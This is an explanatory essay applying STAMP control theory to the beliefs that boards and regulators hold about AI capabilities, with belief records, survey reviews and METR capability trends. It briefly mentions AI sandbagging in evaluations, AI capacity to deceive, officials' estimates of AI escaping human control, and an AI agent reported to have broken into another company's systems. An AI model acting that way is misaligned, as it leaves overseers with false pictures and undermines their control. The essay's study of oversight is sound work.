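# Flawed process models of AI capabilities held by boards, executives and regulators

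## How an overseer's picture of AI can be wrong, and why that causes harm

Boards, executives, regulators and lawmakers can direct or restrict AI systems and the companies that build them. They base these decisions on what they believe AI can do. Engineers who use STAMP, a theory of how accidents happen, call such beliefs a *process model*, meaning a controller's beliefs about the thing it controls. When the process model is wrong, even a careful and well-meaning controller can give a dangerous order or withhold a necessary one.

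Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines have to keep a system within certain limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints, and accidents happen when they fail to. Older methods mostly look for the part that broke, but in modern systems every part may work as designed and the combination can still kill people. The theory comes from work on aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants, so applying it to AI oversight takes some extrapolation.

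A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Here "model" means the trained AI, not the overseer's process model. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI model. Overseers use this measure of effort as a stand-in for capability because a developer can count it before anyone tests the model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A *capability evaluation* is any organised attempt to find out whether an AI model can do a particular thing, such as break into a company's network. It may rely on benchmarks, experts working with the model, or trials in a mock-up of the real setting.

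### The control loop

A thermostat, one of the simplest controllers, acts on a process (the temperature of a room) by switching a heater on. A sensor measures the result and updates the temperature the thermostat has stored. When the stored temperature reaches the setting, the thermostat switches the heater off. A regulator works in the same kind of loop. It acts on a developer and its AI through rules, orders and fines, and learns what happened from test results, incident reports and inspections.

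Leveson draws on control theory for four conditions that any controller must meet. The first is having a goal. For an agency that oversees AI, the goal might be to keep any AI model that would let amateurs break into hospital networks off the market. The agency meets the action condition if it can stop or delay a release. To meet the model condition, it needs some picture of what AI models can do and how developers will respond to an order. To meet the observability condition, it must be able to find out the current state of things, for example by running its own capability evaluations. An agency with a clear mandate and heavy fines but no way of learning what the newest AI models can do fails the observability condition and will soon fail the model condition too.

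Feedback limits how well an overseer can control AI. As Leveson states, no control system performs better than its measuring channel. Delays limit control further. A command may take time to arrive, as when a new rule binds only after months. The process may take time to respond, as when a company needs time to withdraw a product. The sensor may take readings only at intervals, and an AI system may be evaluated once before release and never again. An overseer's picture of an AI system can therefore be out of date, even if it was accurate when formed, because the system has since changed.

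Leveson says a process model contains three kinds of information: how the variables in the system relate to one another, what values they have now, and how the system can move from one state to another. It can be as small as a thermostat's, with a couple of numbers and a rule or two, or as large as the one needed for air traffic control. An overseer of AI might believe that more training compute yields a more capable AI model (a relation), that no AI model on sale can carry out a network intrusion unaided (a current state), and that capabilities grow slowly enough for a yearly review to catch up with them (a way of changing). Beliefs about change deserve more attention than they usually get, because someone may be right about what AI can do this month and badly wrong about what it will be able to do by the time a rule takes effect.

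### Two false beliefs, one on a ferry and one in a spacecraft

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its doors open, flooded and capsized. The accident killed 193 people, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. The captain believed the doors were shut, and leaving port would have been normal if they had been.

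The captain had no good way of knowing better. The UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* recounts that the chief officer reported nothing to him, the company's standing orders did not mention the doors, and he was following the system that every earlier captain of the ship had used. Under that system, a captain who heard nothing assumed that all was well. The company's ferries had sailed with doors open on at least five earlier occasions. Management heard about some of these, but the captains of the other ferries did not. Crews had also asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* reported that management turned the idea down with the remark, "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?"

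The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999, shows the same fault in software. Its landing program had to cut the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs during descent could also trigger those sensors. Nobody had written a requirement for the software to ignore such false signals, so it recorded a landing that had not happened and shut down the engines. The craft was then about 40 metres above the ground, according to Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on a hazard analysis method based on STAMP.

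NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) calls early engine shutdown the most probable cause of the loss, but says the cause can't be known for certain because the craft sent no data during its descent. The report also found that engineers had run the system test with the touchdown sensors wrongly wired and had not repeated it with the right wiring, so the results described a different configuration from the one that flew. An evaluation of an early version of an AI model has a similar weakness if the developer trains the model further before release.

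### Every level needs its own picture

Boards and regulators are further from what they control than the captain and the landing software were, but Leveson holds that they also need a process model, at a different level of detail. The manager of an oil refinery may need to know how well staff maintain the safety equipment, how well trained the workforce is, and whether people follow the safety requirements and the requirements work. The chief executive of the oil company needs much less detail about any one refinery and a broader view of safety across them all. By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI company don't need the score on each benchmark, but they do need to know whether the company's AI can now do something that its safeguards were not designed to withstand.

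Higher levels can share the errors of lower ones. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, a 2026 restatement of the theory that expressly counts managers among the controllers, describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators and designers all believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst in the reactor, which would have made a runaway reaction impossible. The belief had once been correct and was based on scientific tests. The composition of the catalyst changed over the years, but nobody tested again, even though the new catalyst had caused similar incidents at other Shell sites. The Dutch regulators were in no position to catch the mistake, because at their yearly inspections they looked for the right documented procedures and made a few spot checks on whether the plant used them.

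The Moerdijk case has a close parallel in AI oversight. A finding about one generation of AI models ("it gives novices no real help with this") easily becomes a standing belief about AI, even though the models keep changing.

Levels of an organisation can also misunderstand each other without anyone lying. NASA's reviewers found that headquarters gave its Jet Propulsion Laboratory objectives and constraints for the Mars programme, which the laboratory's managers took as fixed orders, including those on cost. Anxious to please a customer, the managers responded with advocacy when they should have given a rigorous account of the risks, and headquarters took their response as agreement. The reviewers partly blame this exchange for the thin safety margins behind the loss of two spacecraft.

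### Four ways for a decision to be unsafe

A false belief causes harm only when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. STAMP analysts sort the resulting decisions, which they call *unsafe control actions*, into four kinds. Leveson and Thomas say the list is provably complete. The examples below are invented.

1. The overseer does not take an action that safety requires. A regulator has the power to demand a security test before release and leaves it unused, although the AI model in question can break into hospital networks.
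2. The overseer takes an action that creates a hazard. A health ministry tells clinics to let an AI system pick out the urgent cases, a job it often gets wrong.
3. The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. A board commissions its first evaluation of a frontier model a month after the launch.
4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long. An executive ends the monitoring of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) after three quiet weeks, while the agent still has the access that made monitoring necessary.

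None of the four examples mentions what the overseer believed. Leveson and Thomas insist that the description of an unsafe action should give the real circumstances that make it unsafe, and that the controller's belief belongs in the explanation of why it happened. In their example of an automatic brake, "brakes during a normal takeoff" is a correct entry, and "brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is not. This rule leaves the analyst free to discover that the belief was correct and something else went wrong.

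### Assuming too little and assuming too much

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas most directly to AI capability. Among the ways a human controller's process model can fail, it describes two that are opposites.

Overseers make an *underestimate* when they assume an AI is less capable than it is. New abilities may have emerged unnoticed, or the AI may have performed below its real level in testing, which researchers call sandbagging. The overseers then build safeguards for a weaker system, and the AI in use can do things that nobody checked the safeguards against. An event that reveals an underestimate to the overseers who made it is a *capability surprise*. Overseers make an *overestimate* when they assume an AI is more capable than it is. They come to rely on it for work that needs a more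 capable system, and control fails when the AI cannot do the job.

Barrett and colleagues analyse only the people who operate a system with AI inside it, leaving out management and regulators, and they call their table of causes preliminary. Applying the two errors to boards and agencies is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one if Leveson is right that every level needs a process model. A second limit, more important in practice, is that capability is only one of the things they say a controller can misjudge, alongside the AI's goals, its past behaviour, its awareness of its own situation and its capacity to deceive. An overseer could judge the AI's capabilities correctly and still make a serious mistake about one of the others.

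Underestimating AI in one area does not offset overestimating it in another. A ministry may underestimate how much AI can help an intruder and, in the same week, overestimate how much it can help a caseworker. Which error is safer depends on the decision. It is usually safer to overestimate an AI system when judging what it might do in hostile hands, and to underestimate it when deciding whether to put it in charge of a control room overnight. There are exceptions, because a needless restriction can also do harm, for instance by keeping a sound medical tool out of use.

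### Other faults that lead to the same decision

Bad decisions about AI can have causes other than ignorance. Suppose a developer's board approves the release of a frontier model, and criminals with little skill then use it to break into hospital networks. Several different faults could have led the board to approve the release, and they call for different remedies.

| Fault | What happened at the board | What would repair it |
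|---|---|---|
| Wrong process model | The evaluation in the board papers showed the ability. The directors took it for a laboratory curiosity and believed that criminals could not use it. | Correct the belief |
| Missing feedback | Nobody ran an evaluation, or the result stopped at a middle manager. | Build the test and the reporting line |
| Bad decision rule | The directors knew of the ability. Company policy made release depend only on a chemical-weapons test, and they followed the policy. | Rewrite the policy |
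| Conflicting goals | The directors knew, the policy called for delay, and they approved the release to get ahead of a rival. | Change the incentives, or give the decision to someone else |

Missing feedback tends to produce a wrong process model, but each can occur without the other. Leveson and Thomas distinguish controllers that receive false information, misread or ignore true information, receive information late, or lack it because it does not exist. Their brake controller can receive a true reading of zero wheel speed, which occurs for a moment while the anti-skid function is working, and wrongly conclude that the aircraft has stopped. More sensors of the same type would not help. Directors who have never seen an evaluation may still guess an AI system's capabilities correctly. Telling such a board the truth once would make its belief correct that day, but without a reporting line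 the belief will become inaccurate again.

The handbook's example of a bad decision rule is a flight crew who see a warning that their brake controller is faulty but leave it on because their operating procedures do not include switching it off. A briefing on brake faults would not help them, because they already have the information they need.

### Would a true belief have changed the decision?

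To tell these faults apart, we can ask whether the overseer would have decided differently with a true belief about what the AI could do, but the same goals, powers and rules. If so, the process model was a cause of the decision; if not, the cause lies elsewhere, even if the belief was false. This test goes a step beyond the handbook but relies on its distinction between real circumstances and beliefs. The *Herald* is an easy case, because its captain would presumably have stayed at the quay if he had known that the doors were open.

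The hard case is an overseer who knows the risk and accepts it. A chief executive might read the evaluation, believe it, and release the AI model anyway because a competitor is about to release a similar one. Barrett and colleagues describe people who see that they should take a system offline or restrict it but will not, because revenue or essential services depend on it or because powerful interests want it to continue. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a problem with how the controller chooses its actions, not with its process model. That seems right, since the executive's beliefs about the AI's capabilities are already accurate. More information about AI will not change such a person's decision, so the argument has to be about what is worth risking and who is entitled to risk it.

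Still, the claim that "they knew the risk" needs checking. The executive may have been right about the AI but wrong about something else the decision depended on, such as whether the competitor was about to launch or whether the company could withdraw the AI model if things went badly. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to look at beliefs about future behaviour and about other controllers too, and the test applies to each belief separately. The executive may also have understood the risk only vaguely. Someone can agree that an AI model "carries cyber risk" while expecting only a few nuisance attacks, and that expectation is then the belief that shaped the decision. It helps to ask what the executive expected to happen, and how often.

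Overseers' interests can also influence what they believe. Barrett and colleagues note that decision-makers who have staked money and reputation on an AI project may resist acknowledging problems that would force them to shut it down. Such a case meets the test, since a true belief would have changed the decision, but a briefing may not correct the belief for long if the interest remains.

For a regulator, the executive's willingness to accept the risk is part of the system it oversees. If the regulator expects developers to hold back once they know of a danger, but a developer will not, the regulator's own process model is wrong.

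Nobody can rerun a decision, so applying the test always requires judgment. That judgment can draw on what the overseer did in a similar case with better information, what it had committed itself to beforehand, and how it behaved when the truth came out. Such evidence counts against the ferry company, because management had heard of ships leaving port with their doors open and carried on as before.

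### Can a board believe anything?

The concept of belief may seem to apply better to a ferry captain than to a board of twelve or an agency with a thousand staff, because boards and agencies have no mind. Their members disagree, and some of them have not read the papers.

In STAMP, a board or an agency can be a controller if it takes actions and receives feedback. Leveson and Thomas treat two or three pilots as a single "flight crew" on the same grounds. A board's resolutions and an agency's rules make sense only if certain things are true of AI. Suppose an agency applies its safety rules only to AI models above some level of training compute. This makes sense only if training runs below that level do not produce dangerous capabilities, so that is the agency's working belief, whether or not any official would state it. Such assumptions can also serve as the basis for warning indicators. Similarly,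 whoever wrote the ferry company's note about the indicator lights assumed that the door would be shut because shutting it was someone's job.

An institution can act on a belief that no member holds in full. Leveson describes the loss of a Milstar satellite after a typing error on a data tape for the launch vehicle's software. Each group involved in testing thought another group had run the software with the actual tape, but none had. The organisation went ahead as though the test had been done, and interviews with any one group would have revealed only a reasonable assumption about its colleagues.

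Treating a group as one controller can hide differences in what its members believe. In another of Leveson's cases, the pilot of an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore switched off his flight director, a cockpit guidance system, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. The copilot did not, and the aircraft went into the wrong mode and crashed short of the runway. An analyst who asked only what "the crew" believed would have missed the cause. So when directors vote the same way for different reasons, it is better to record their separate beliefs than to invent a common one.

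Documents also have gaps. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, focusing on the entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. They brought together eight people from the city administration, civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen's offices to map how the tool and its oversight fit together, then ran a STAMP-based hazard analysis on the resulting map. The participants helped identify hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including a decline in the tool's performance and citizens' inability to contest wrong decisions. This was a small study of one tool, but the Dutch inspectors at Moerdijk had also relied mostly on paperwork. Someone reading an agency's rules or a board's minutes will probably also need to ask the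 people who work under them.

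## Writing down what an overseer believes about AI

An overseer's beliefs about AI are usually scattered across documents and people's memories, where nobody can check them or notice when one goes out of date. A *belief record* is a table that lists each belief in its own row, with its date, its source, how sure the overseer is of it, and which decision depends on it. The analyst compiling the record should write down what the overseer believes, including any mistakes, and leave corrections for later.

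### What goes in each line

The statement has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be false. An example is "Nobody without hacking skills can use an AI model now on sale to break into a large bank", which specifies the people, the AI and the task. "AI poses a growing cyber risk" is too vague, because almost nothing could show it to be wrong.

An overseer may have last affirmed a belief long after someone gathered the evidence for it, so the record needs both dates. At the Moerdijk chemical plant, a record with both would have shown how old the catalyst tests were.

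The source is whatever persuaded the overseer, such as a test result, a newspaper article or a vendor's talk. "None" is a valid entry and is often informative.

The analyst should record confidence as a number if the overseer will give one. For beliefs about timing, the method in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is worth copying. The researchers asked officials for the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2060 is much less sure than someone who answers 2031, 2032 and 2034, though both give the same middle year. Some of the researchers' other questions let people answer "unsure". If a document doesn't state a confidence level, the analyst should write "not stated" rather than guess from its tone.

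The last entry is the decision that depends on the belief. If the belief could be false without changing any decision, the overseer can delete the line to keep the record short.

### Five subjects to cover

*Present capability* means what the best available AI can do when someone competent makes a serious attempt. *Reliability* means how often it succeeds in ordinary use. An overseer needs a belief about each, since one success in twenty tries would make an AI useless for processing insurance claims but might be enough for a criminal who can keep trying.

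The US Congressional Research Service provides a real example of a belief about reliability, with most of the entry filled in. In June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that when the service tried AI on bill summaries, under 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The source was the service's own trial, and the decision was a request for $1.6 million to hire AI staff and obtain a specialised model. The written belief should cover only what the trial tested, because the trial gives much weaker support to the broader claim that AI cannot summarise legislation.

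*Rate of change* covers how soon the first two beliefs will go out of date. *Unreleased models* are those a developer has built but not put on sale. Overseers easily forget these models and act as if the products on the market were the best that exist.

The fifth subject is *how well safeguards work*, both the developer's and the overseer's own. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour, 48% of the officials said it depends entirely on implementation. That is a sensible answer to a general question, but a record has to state what the overseer believes about a particular system.

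### A worked example

The record below describes an invented bank supervisor on 16 March 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model gave real bank supervisors reason to revisit their assumptions. Everything in the table is invented except one cited source, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote to inform policymakers. The staff summary of that report is also invented.

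| Subject | What the supervisor believes | Source and its date | Confidence | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present capability | AI models on sale speed up skilled attackers but cannot get an unskilled one into a large bank's payment system. | Staff summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | 85% | Require no extra security tests of banks this year |
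| Rate of change | This will remain so until the end of 2027. | The head of cyber risk's own judgement, March 2026 | 70% | Review the testing rule in January 2028 |
| Reliability | AI tools that screen payments for money laundering miss no more than the human teams did. | Figures from two banks, autumn 2025 | 60% | Let banks cut the staff who recheck the results |
| Unreleased models | No developer has a model much better at breaking into networks than those on sale. | None | Not stated | Make no arrangement to hear from developers before a launch |
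| Safeguards | Developers' safeguards would keep criminals from using a dangerous model. | A developer's presentation, November 2025 | 75% | Leave an AI-assisted attack on several banks out of the crisis plan |

Some weak points are visible in the record even before anyone checks these beliefs. The supervisor is 85% sure that unskilled attackers can't get in now and, if that is true, 70% sure that it will stay true until the end of 2027. Multiplying the two gives about a 60% chance that the belief behind its testing rule is true now and will stay true until the review, which leaves about a 40% chance that it is already false or will become false before then. The supervisor might well choose an earlier review date if someone pointed this out.

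The line on unreleased models has no source because, in this example, nobody had raised the question. The supervisor had still answered it in practice by making no arrangement with developers. The first line cites a staff summary of a long report, which is a respectable source but awkward to check. It would be better to cite the passage the staff relied on.

### Finding beliefs in documents

Minutes mostly record decisions, so the analyst has to infer the belief behind each one. If a board approves an AI assistant for insurance claims and halves the team that checks them, it presumably believes that the assistant rarely makes costly mistakes. The analyst should mark this belief "inferred" and show it to the directors, who may reply that they expected many mistakes but thought they would be cheap to fix.

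A risk register lists an organisation's risks, how likely the organisation thinks each one is, and what it does about each. "AI-assisted fraud: unlikely" records a belief about present capability, and "covered by staff training" records one about safeguards. If a rating has stayed the same over several years of registers, despite new generations of AI models, someone may simply have copied it forward.

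Officials write impact assessments to estimate what a proposed rule would cost and achieve. The most useful part is often the baseline, their forecast of what will happen without the rule, because they have to assume something about how fast AI will improve, and some assume without noticing that it won't improve.

Recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it, are more explicit. But negotiators bargain over the wording, so a recital may state a compromise view that none of them held. It also records what they thought when drafting the law, which may be years before the law applies.

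Speeches need the most caution. In February 2026 Baroness Berger asked the British government in the House of Lords when it expected AI to surpass human capabilities. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believe this could happen by 2030. An analyst could write that the government considers 2030 possible enough to mention, but not that it expects superhuman AI by then, because Lord Leong attributed the view to unnamed experts and "could" might mean anything from 5% to 50%. The analyst could then ask which experts the government had in mind, and whether any of its plans would change if they were right.

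Some statements mix a belief with a judgement about what is worth risking. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the claim in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the match between what an AI does and what people intend it to do.) This claim depends on beliefs about how quickly rivals will gain from AI and how badly an imperfectly aligned system might behave. Only those beliefs belong in the record, because no test of an AI system could disprove the judgement that one risk outweighs the other.

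### Questions that test knowledge

An interviewer who wants to find out what directors know about AI has to ask questions they can get wrong, because asking whether they understand AI only shows how confident they are.

| Subject | Measures self-confidence | Tests knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | Are you up to date with what AI can do? | Which of these eight tasks can the best AI on sale do unaided? (It can do some of them and not others.) |
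| Rate of change | Do you appreciate how fast AI is moving? | By what year is there a 10% chance that AI can do the remaining tasks? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? |
| Reliability | Do you trust our claims assistant? | Of the last 1,000 claims it handled, how many did staff have to correct? |
| Unreleased models | Do you follow what developers are working on? | How long did our supplier have its newest model before customers could use it? |
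| Safeguards | Are you comfortable with our safeguards? | When did someone last try to get past them, and what happened? |

The interviewer should settle the right answers beforehand, except for forecasts, which can be scored only once the outcome is known. "I don't know" should count as a good answer when it is true, or people will guess. After each answer, the interviewer can ask "How do you know?" to identify the source of the belief, and "What would you do differently if that were false?" to identify the decision that depends on it.

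It is safer to collect answers in writing, from each person separately, before any discussion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed officials, 16 of them by interview, and warn that those 16 may have favoured answers that would make a good impression. A director answering in front of the chair has more reason to try to make one.

Asking people at different levels the same question also helps. Pearl Meyer, which advises companies on leadership and executive pay, did this with 108 directors and executives in February and March 2026. *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 49% of one group of executives put data quality, infrastructure and security among the top factors in their company's readiness for AI, compared with only 18% of directors. Bad data makes an AI system's results unreliable, so the directors may have overlooked a cause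 of failure that was obvious to people closer to the work. The sample is small, though, and the survey didn't establish which group was right.

### What surveys of boards show

In September 2026 PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) reported the views of about 600 directors of US public companies. Asked to pick up to three skills that their board needs to strengthen, 71% included AI. But when they evaluate a candidate for the board, only 27% consider specialised expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, very important, against 81% for fit with the board's culture. Some of the others may still think expertise matters, since they could give it a lower rating than "very". Similarly, of the directors who want a colleague replaced, only 36% say their board takes skill gaps into account when it plans for successors.

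Audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and often its risks, gave similar answers. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, a joint project with the Center for Audit Quality, drew on answers from nearly 250 members. 82% called their oversight of AI emerging or limited, and 70% named technology, including AI, as the skill their committee most needed.

The firms behind these surveys sell services to the people they question. PwC and Deloitte sell audits and advice to large companies, and some of the findings closely match the sponsor's business. Pearl Meyer found that leadership teams work together badly. *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report 2026* (Ruiz, 2026), from the insurance broker WTW, found that many boards lack AI skills and "insurance readiness". A firm's business can affect which questions it asks and how it presents the answers,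 though this doesn't make the percentages false. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*, which lists the firm's AI assurance leader among its contacts, reports that 71% of directors called AI the capability "most in need of strengthening", but directors could choose up to three.

A bigger difficulty is that admitting a lack of skill is different from being wrong about AI. A director who asks for more training may have an accurate, modest idea of what AI can do, while a colleague who feels no such need may be badly wrong. The share who admit to a gap could even rise as boards learn more and discover what they had missed. The 71% figure is decent evidence that directors feel unprepared, but it doesn't show whether they underestimate AI, overestimate it or have it about right.

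### What surveys of legislators and officials show

Surveys of legislators are even less help, because most ask about feelings or preferences, which someone could report without any idea of what AI can do. YouGov found that only 23% of British MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). That figure is old, and it measures self-confidence. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, told a House panel in March 2026 that staff in every session say they feel behind on AI. Other surveys ask about policy. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* uses answers from 129 state legislators to study partisanship. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes a poll in which 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules.

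The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is much closer to what a belief record needs. It covers 111 people who work on US national security, 87% of them current or former government employees. Of those who gave a forecast, 63% expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) by 2032, and 80% by 2035. In written answers, respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI, and one wrote that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still."

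Most of the colleagues described in that complaint did not take part in the survey. The researchers recruited through professional networks, sent 350 invitations, and warn that their sample may contain too many people who already think AI is important. About 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey is therefore good evidence of what officials who deal with AI believe, but weaker evidence about everyone else in their departments. Its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, also has a cause to promote. It hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

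No one can judge whether the officials' dates are right without knowing what they meant by AGI. The researchers note that the dates are close to those of some professional forecasters. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI by 2050. That survey defined the arrival of AGI as the point when more than half of the panel would agree that it exists, and a panel might take years to agree about a system already in use. The 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 may come partly from this definition and partly from who was surveyed or when. A record of the forecast "AGI by 2032" therefore needs to include the definition of AGI behind it.

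Agreement among officials doesn't show that they are right. At the survey's launch, Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser, said 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes her as finding less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. On other questions, the officials disagreed widely. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, so recording "the officials' view" as one in three would misdescribe most of them.

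The survey ran from 30 April 2026, just after the news of Claude Mythos, to 15 July, shortly before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that many respondents said they had already had to revise their predictions in the preceding few months. Anyone who copies one of these forecasts into a belief record should date it to those eleven weeks and ask the official again before relying on it.

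## Checking those beliefs against what AI can do

Checking a belief record means comparing each line with evidence about real AI systems. The invented bank supervisor believes that AI models on sale cannot get an unskilled attacker into a large bank's payment system. The most direct check would be to give unskilled people an AI model and a mock-up of such a system, and see how far they get. If the last such trial used older models, the supervisor also needs to know how fast AI has improved since. General measures of progress help with that but can't replace the trial. Two of them, METR's time horizons and ARC-AGI-3, show how fast measured capabilities can change and how much results depend on how a test is run.

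### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. The AI is usually much faster. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as possible, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. Staff look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation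 and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β expresses how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). For GPT-4 it comes to about four minutes.

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best public model then had a horizon of about an hour. By May 2026, the tasks had become too easy for the models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found that public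 models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games, each designed to be unlike any existing one. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the aim (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge is little help. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people, so an AI that tries everything until something works scores lower.

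People could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored under 1% in March 2026. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. An official who read the paper in April and concluded that AI could not learn an unfamiliar game would have relied on an excellent source, but the conclusion would have been wrong by November.

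### How quickly a belief goes out of date

If horizons double every 3.6 months, an overseer's last good evidence understates current horizons by a factor of 2^(t/3.6), where t is the age of the evidence in months. The table compares this with the error under the older seven-month doubling time.

| Age of the evidence | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
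|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |

A belief's age runs from the date of its evidence. The bank supervisor wrote its record in March 2026 and plans to review the testing rule in January 2028. At the faster rate, horizons would grow about 69-fold in those 22 months. People tend to underestimate this kind of growth, so it helps to calculate it on paper.

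The larger figures in the table assume that the recent rate holds for the whole period, and past growth shows how inaccurate that assumption can be. In the twenty months from March 2025 to November 2026, the best public horizon rose from about one hour to 27 hours, or about 27-fold, whereas the formula gives a 47-fold rise. Progress was slower early in that period. METR also changed its tasks along the way, so the two horizons are not strictly comparable.

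Growth over even a single year is hard to measure precisely. In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main designers gives Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Dividing 27 hours by that gives growth of 5.6 times in a year, well short of tenfold. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so even if the 27-hour figure were exact, growth could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 15 times.

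### Why ten times the horizon is not ten times the danger

It is tempting to read a tenfold longer horizon as ten times as much danger, or ten times as much useful work. Neither follows.

An AI's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. In the original study, horizons at 80% reliability were about five times shorter. If that ratio still holds, an AI with a 27-hour horizon would manage 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about five and a half hours. Some work is worth handing over only if the success rate is 98% or more. METR cannot measure horizons at 99%, because that would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length and almost no scoring mistakes. Success rates also vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed at another third, and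 had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembled the tasks it always failed would get nothing useful from it.

Equal multiples of human time also don't add equal amounts of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a method that let the relation between human time and difficulty be curved. They found it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in the measured horizons.

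The choice of tasks also affects how fast AI seems to improve and how its abilities compare with people's. METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with full instructions and a definite right answer. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so a "two-hour task" may take an established employee much less time. METR's task designers also tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in a year or two, which could make progress look faster than it is on most work. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures after reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) arrived in 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

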